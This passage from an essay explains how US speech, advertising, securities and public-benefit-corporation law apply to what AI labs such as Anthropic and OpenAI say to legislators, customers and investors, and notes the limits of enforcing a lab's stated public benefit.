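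A lab's essay asking Congress to slow down AI is mostly political speech, which the US Constitution protects even when it is slanted. But the boundary between political speech and advertising is disputed. In 2002 California's highest court held that Nike could face a false-advertising lawsuit over statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories, although Nike said it was taking part in a public debate. Nike settled the next year. A lab that describes its own safety practices in a policy essay is in a similar position, because its customers read the essay too.

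An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency had opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs. The inquiry is so far only a request for answers, not a finding that any of them deceived customers.

### Who can enforce the public benefit

Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company is incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires its directors to balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects.

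Only shareholders, not the public, can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. At the closing price on the first day of trading, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares. A rich campaigner could afford that but would probably lose the case, because directors satisfy the law if they are well informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement might approve. If Anthropic's board read a report on a model's dangers, discussed it for an afternoon and then put revenue first, a judge would be unlikely to interfere.

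The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. It can choose its own standards for measuring this, and the law doesn't require an outsider to check the report.

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, its directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' money, when they decide questions of safety and security. On paper, this gives the mission a strict priority over profit that Anthropic's legal form does not. The directors still decide what counts as a safety question, and outsiders would have to judge from OpenAI's release decisions whether they follow the rule, although a state official can question them about it.

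### What stays legal

None of these laws prohibits mixed motives. A founder can want both a safe world and a billion dollars, or only the money, without breaking them, as long as what the company tells investors and customers is true and not misleading. Courts consider an executive's state of mind only to determine whether she knew a statement was false, not why she cared about safety. The law, like the philosophers, treats motives and honesty as separate questions.

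The law also permits a good deal of misleading emphasis. Suppose a lab gives legislators ten pages on how self-improving AI may escape control and one line saying that it is building such AI, while it gives investors ten pages on how self-improvement will help it beat its rivals and one line on the danger. Every sentence is true, and both audiences have received every fact. Courts sometimes side with investors when a company has buried something important, but one clear line in a prospectus is usually enough disclosure, and the legislators have no claim at all.

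Each law also protects only one audience. A judge in a securities case asks what investors understood, and the FTC asks what customers understood. Neither has any reason to ask whether a lab describes itself the same way to legislators as it does to investors. Journalists and campaigners can make that comparison, as Tegmark did, because a prospectus is public. They have less evidence when a lab speaks privately to a few congressional offices, and the public saw Anthropic's draft bill only because somebody leaked it.
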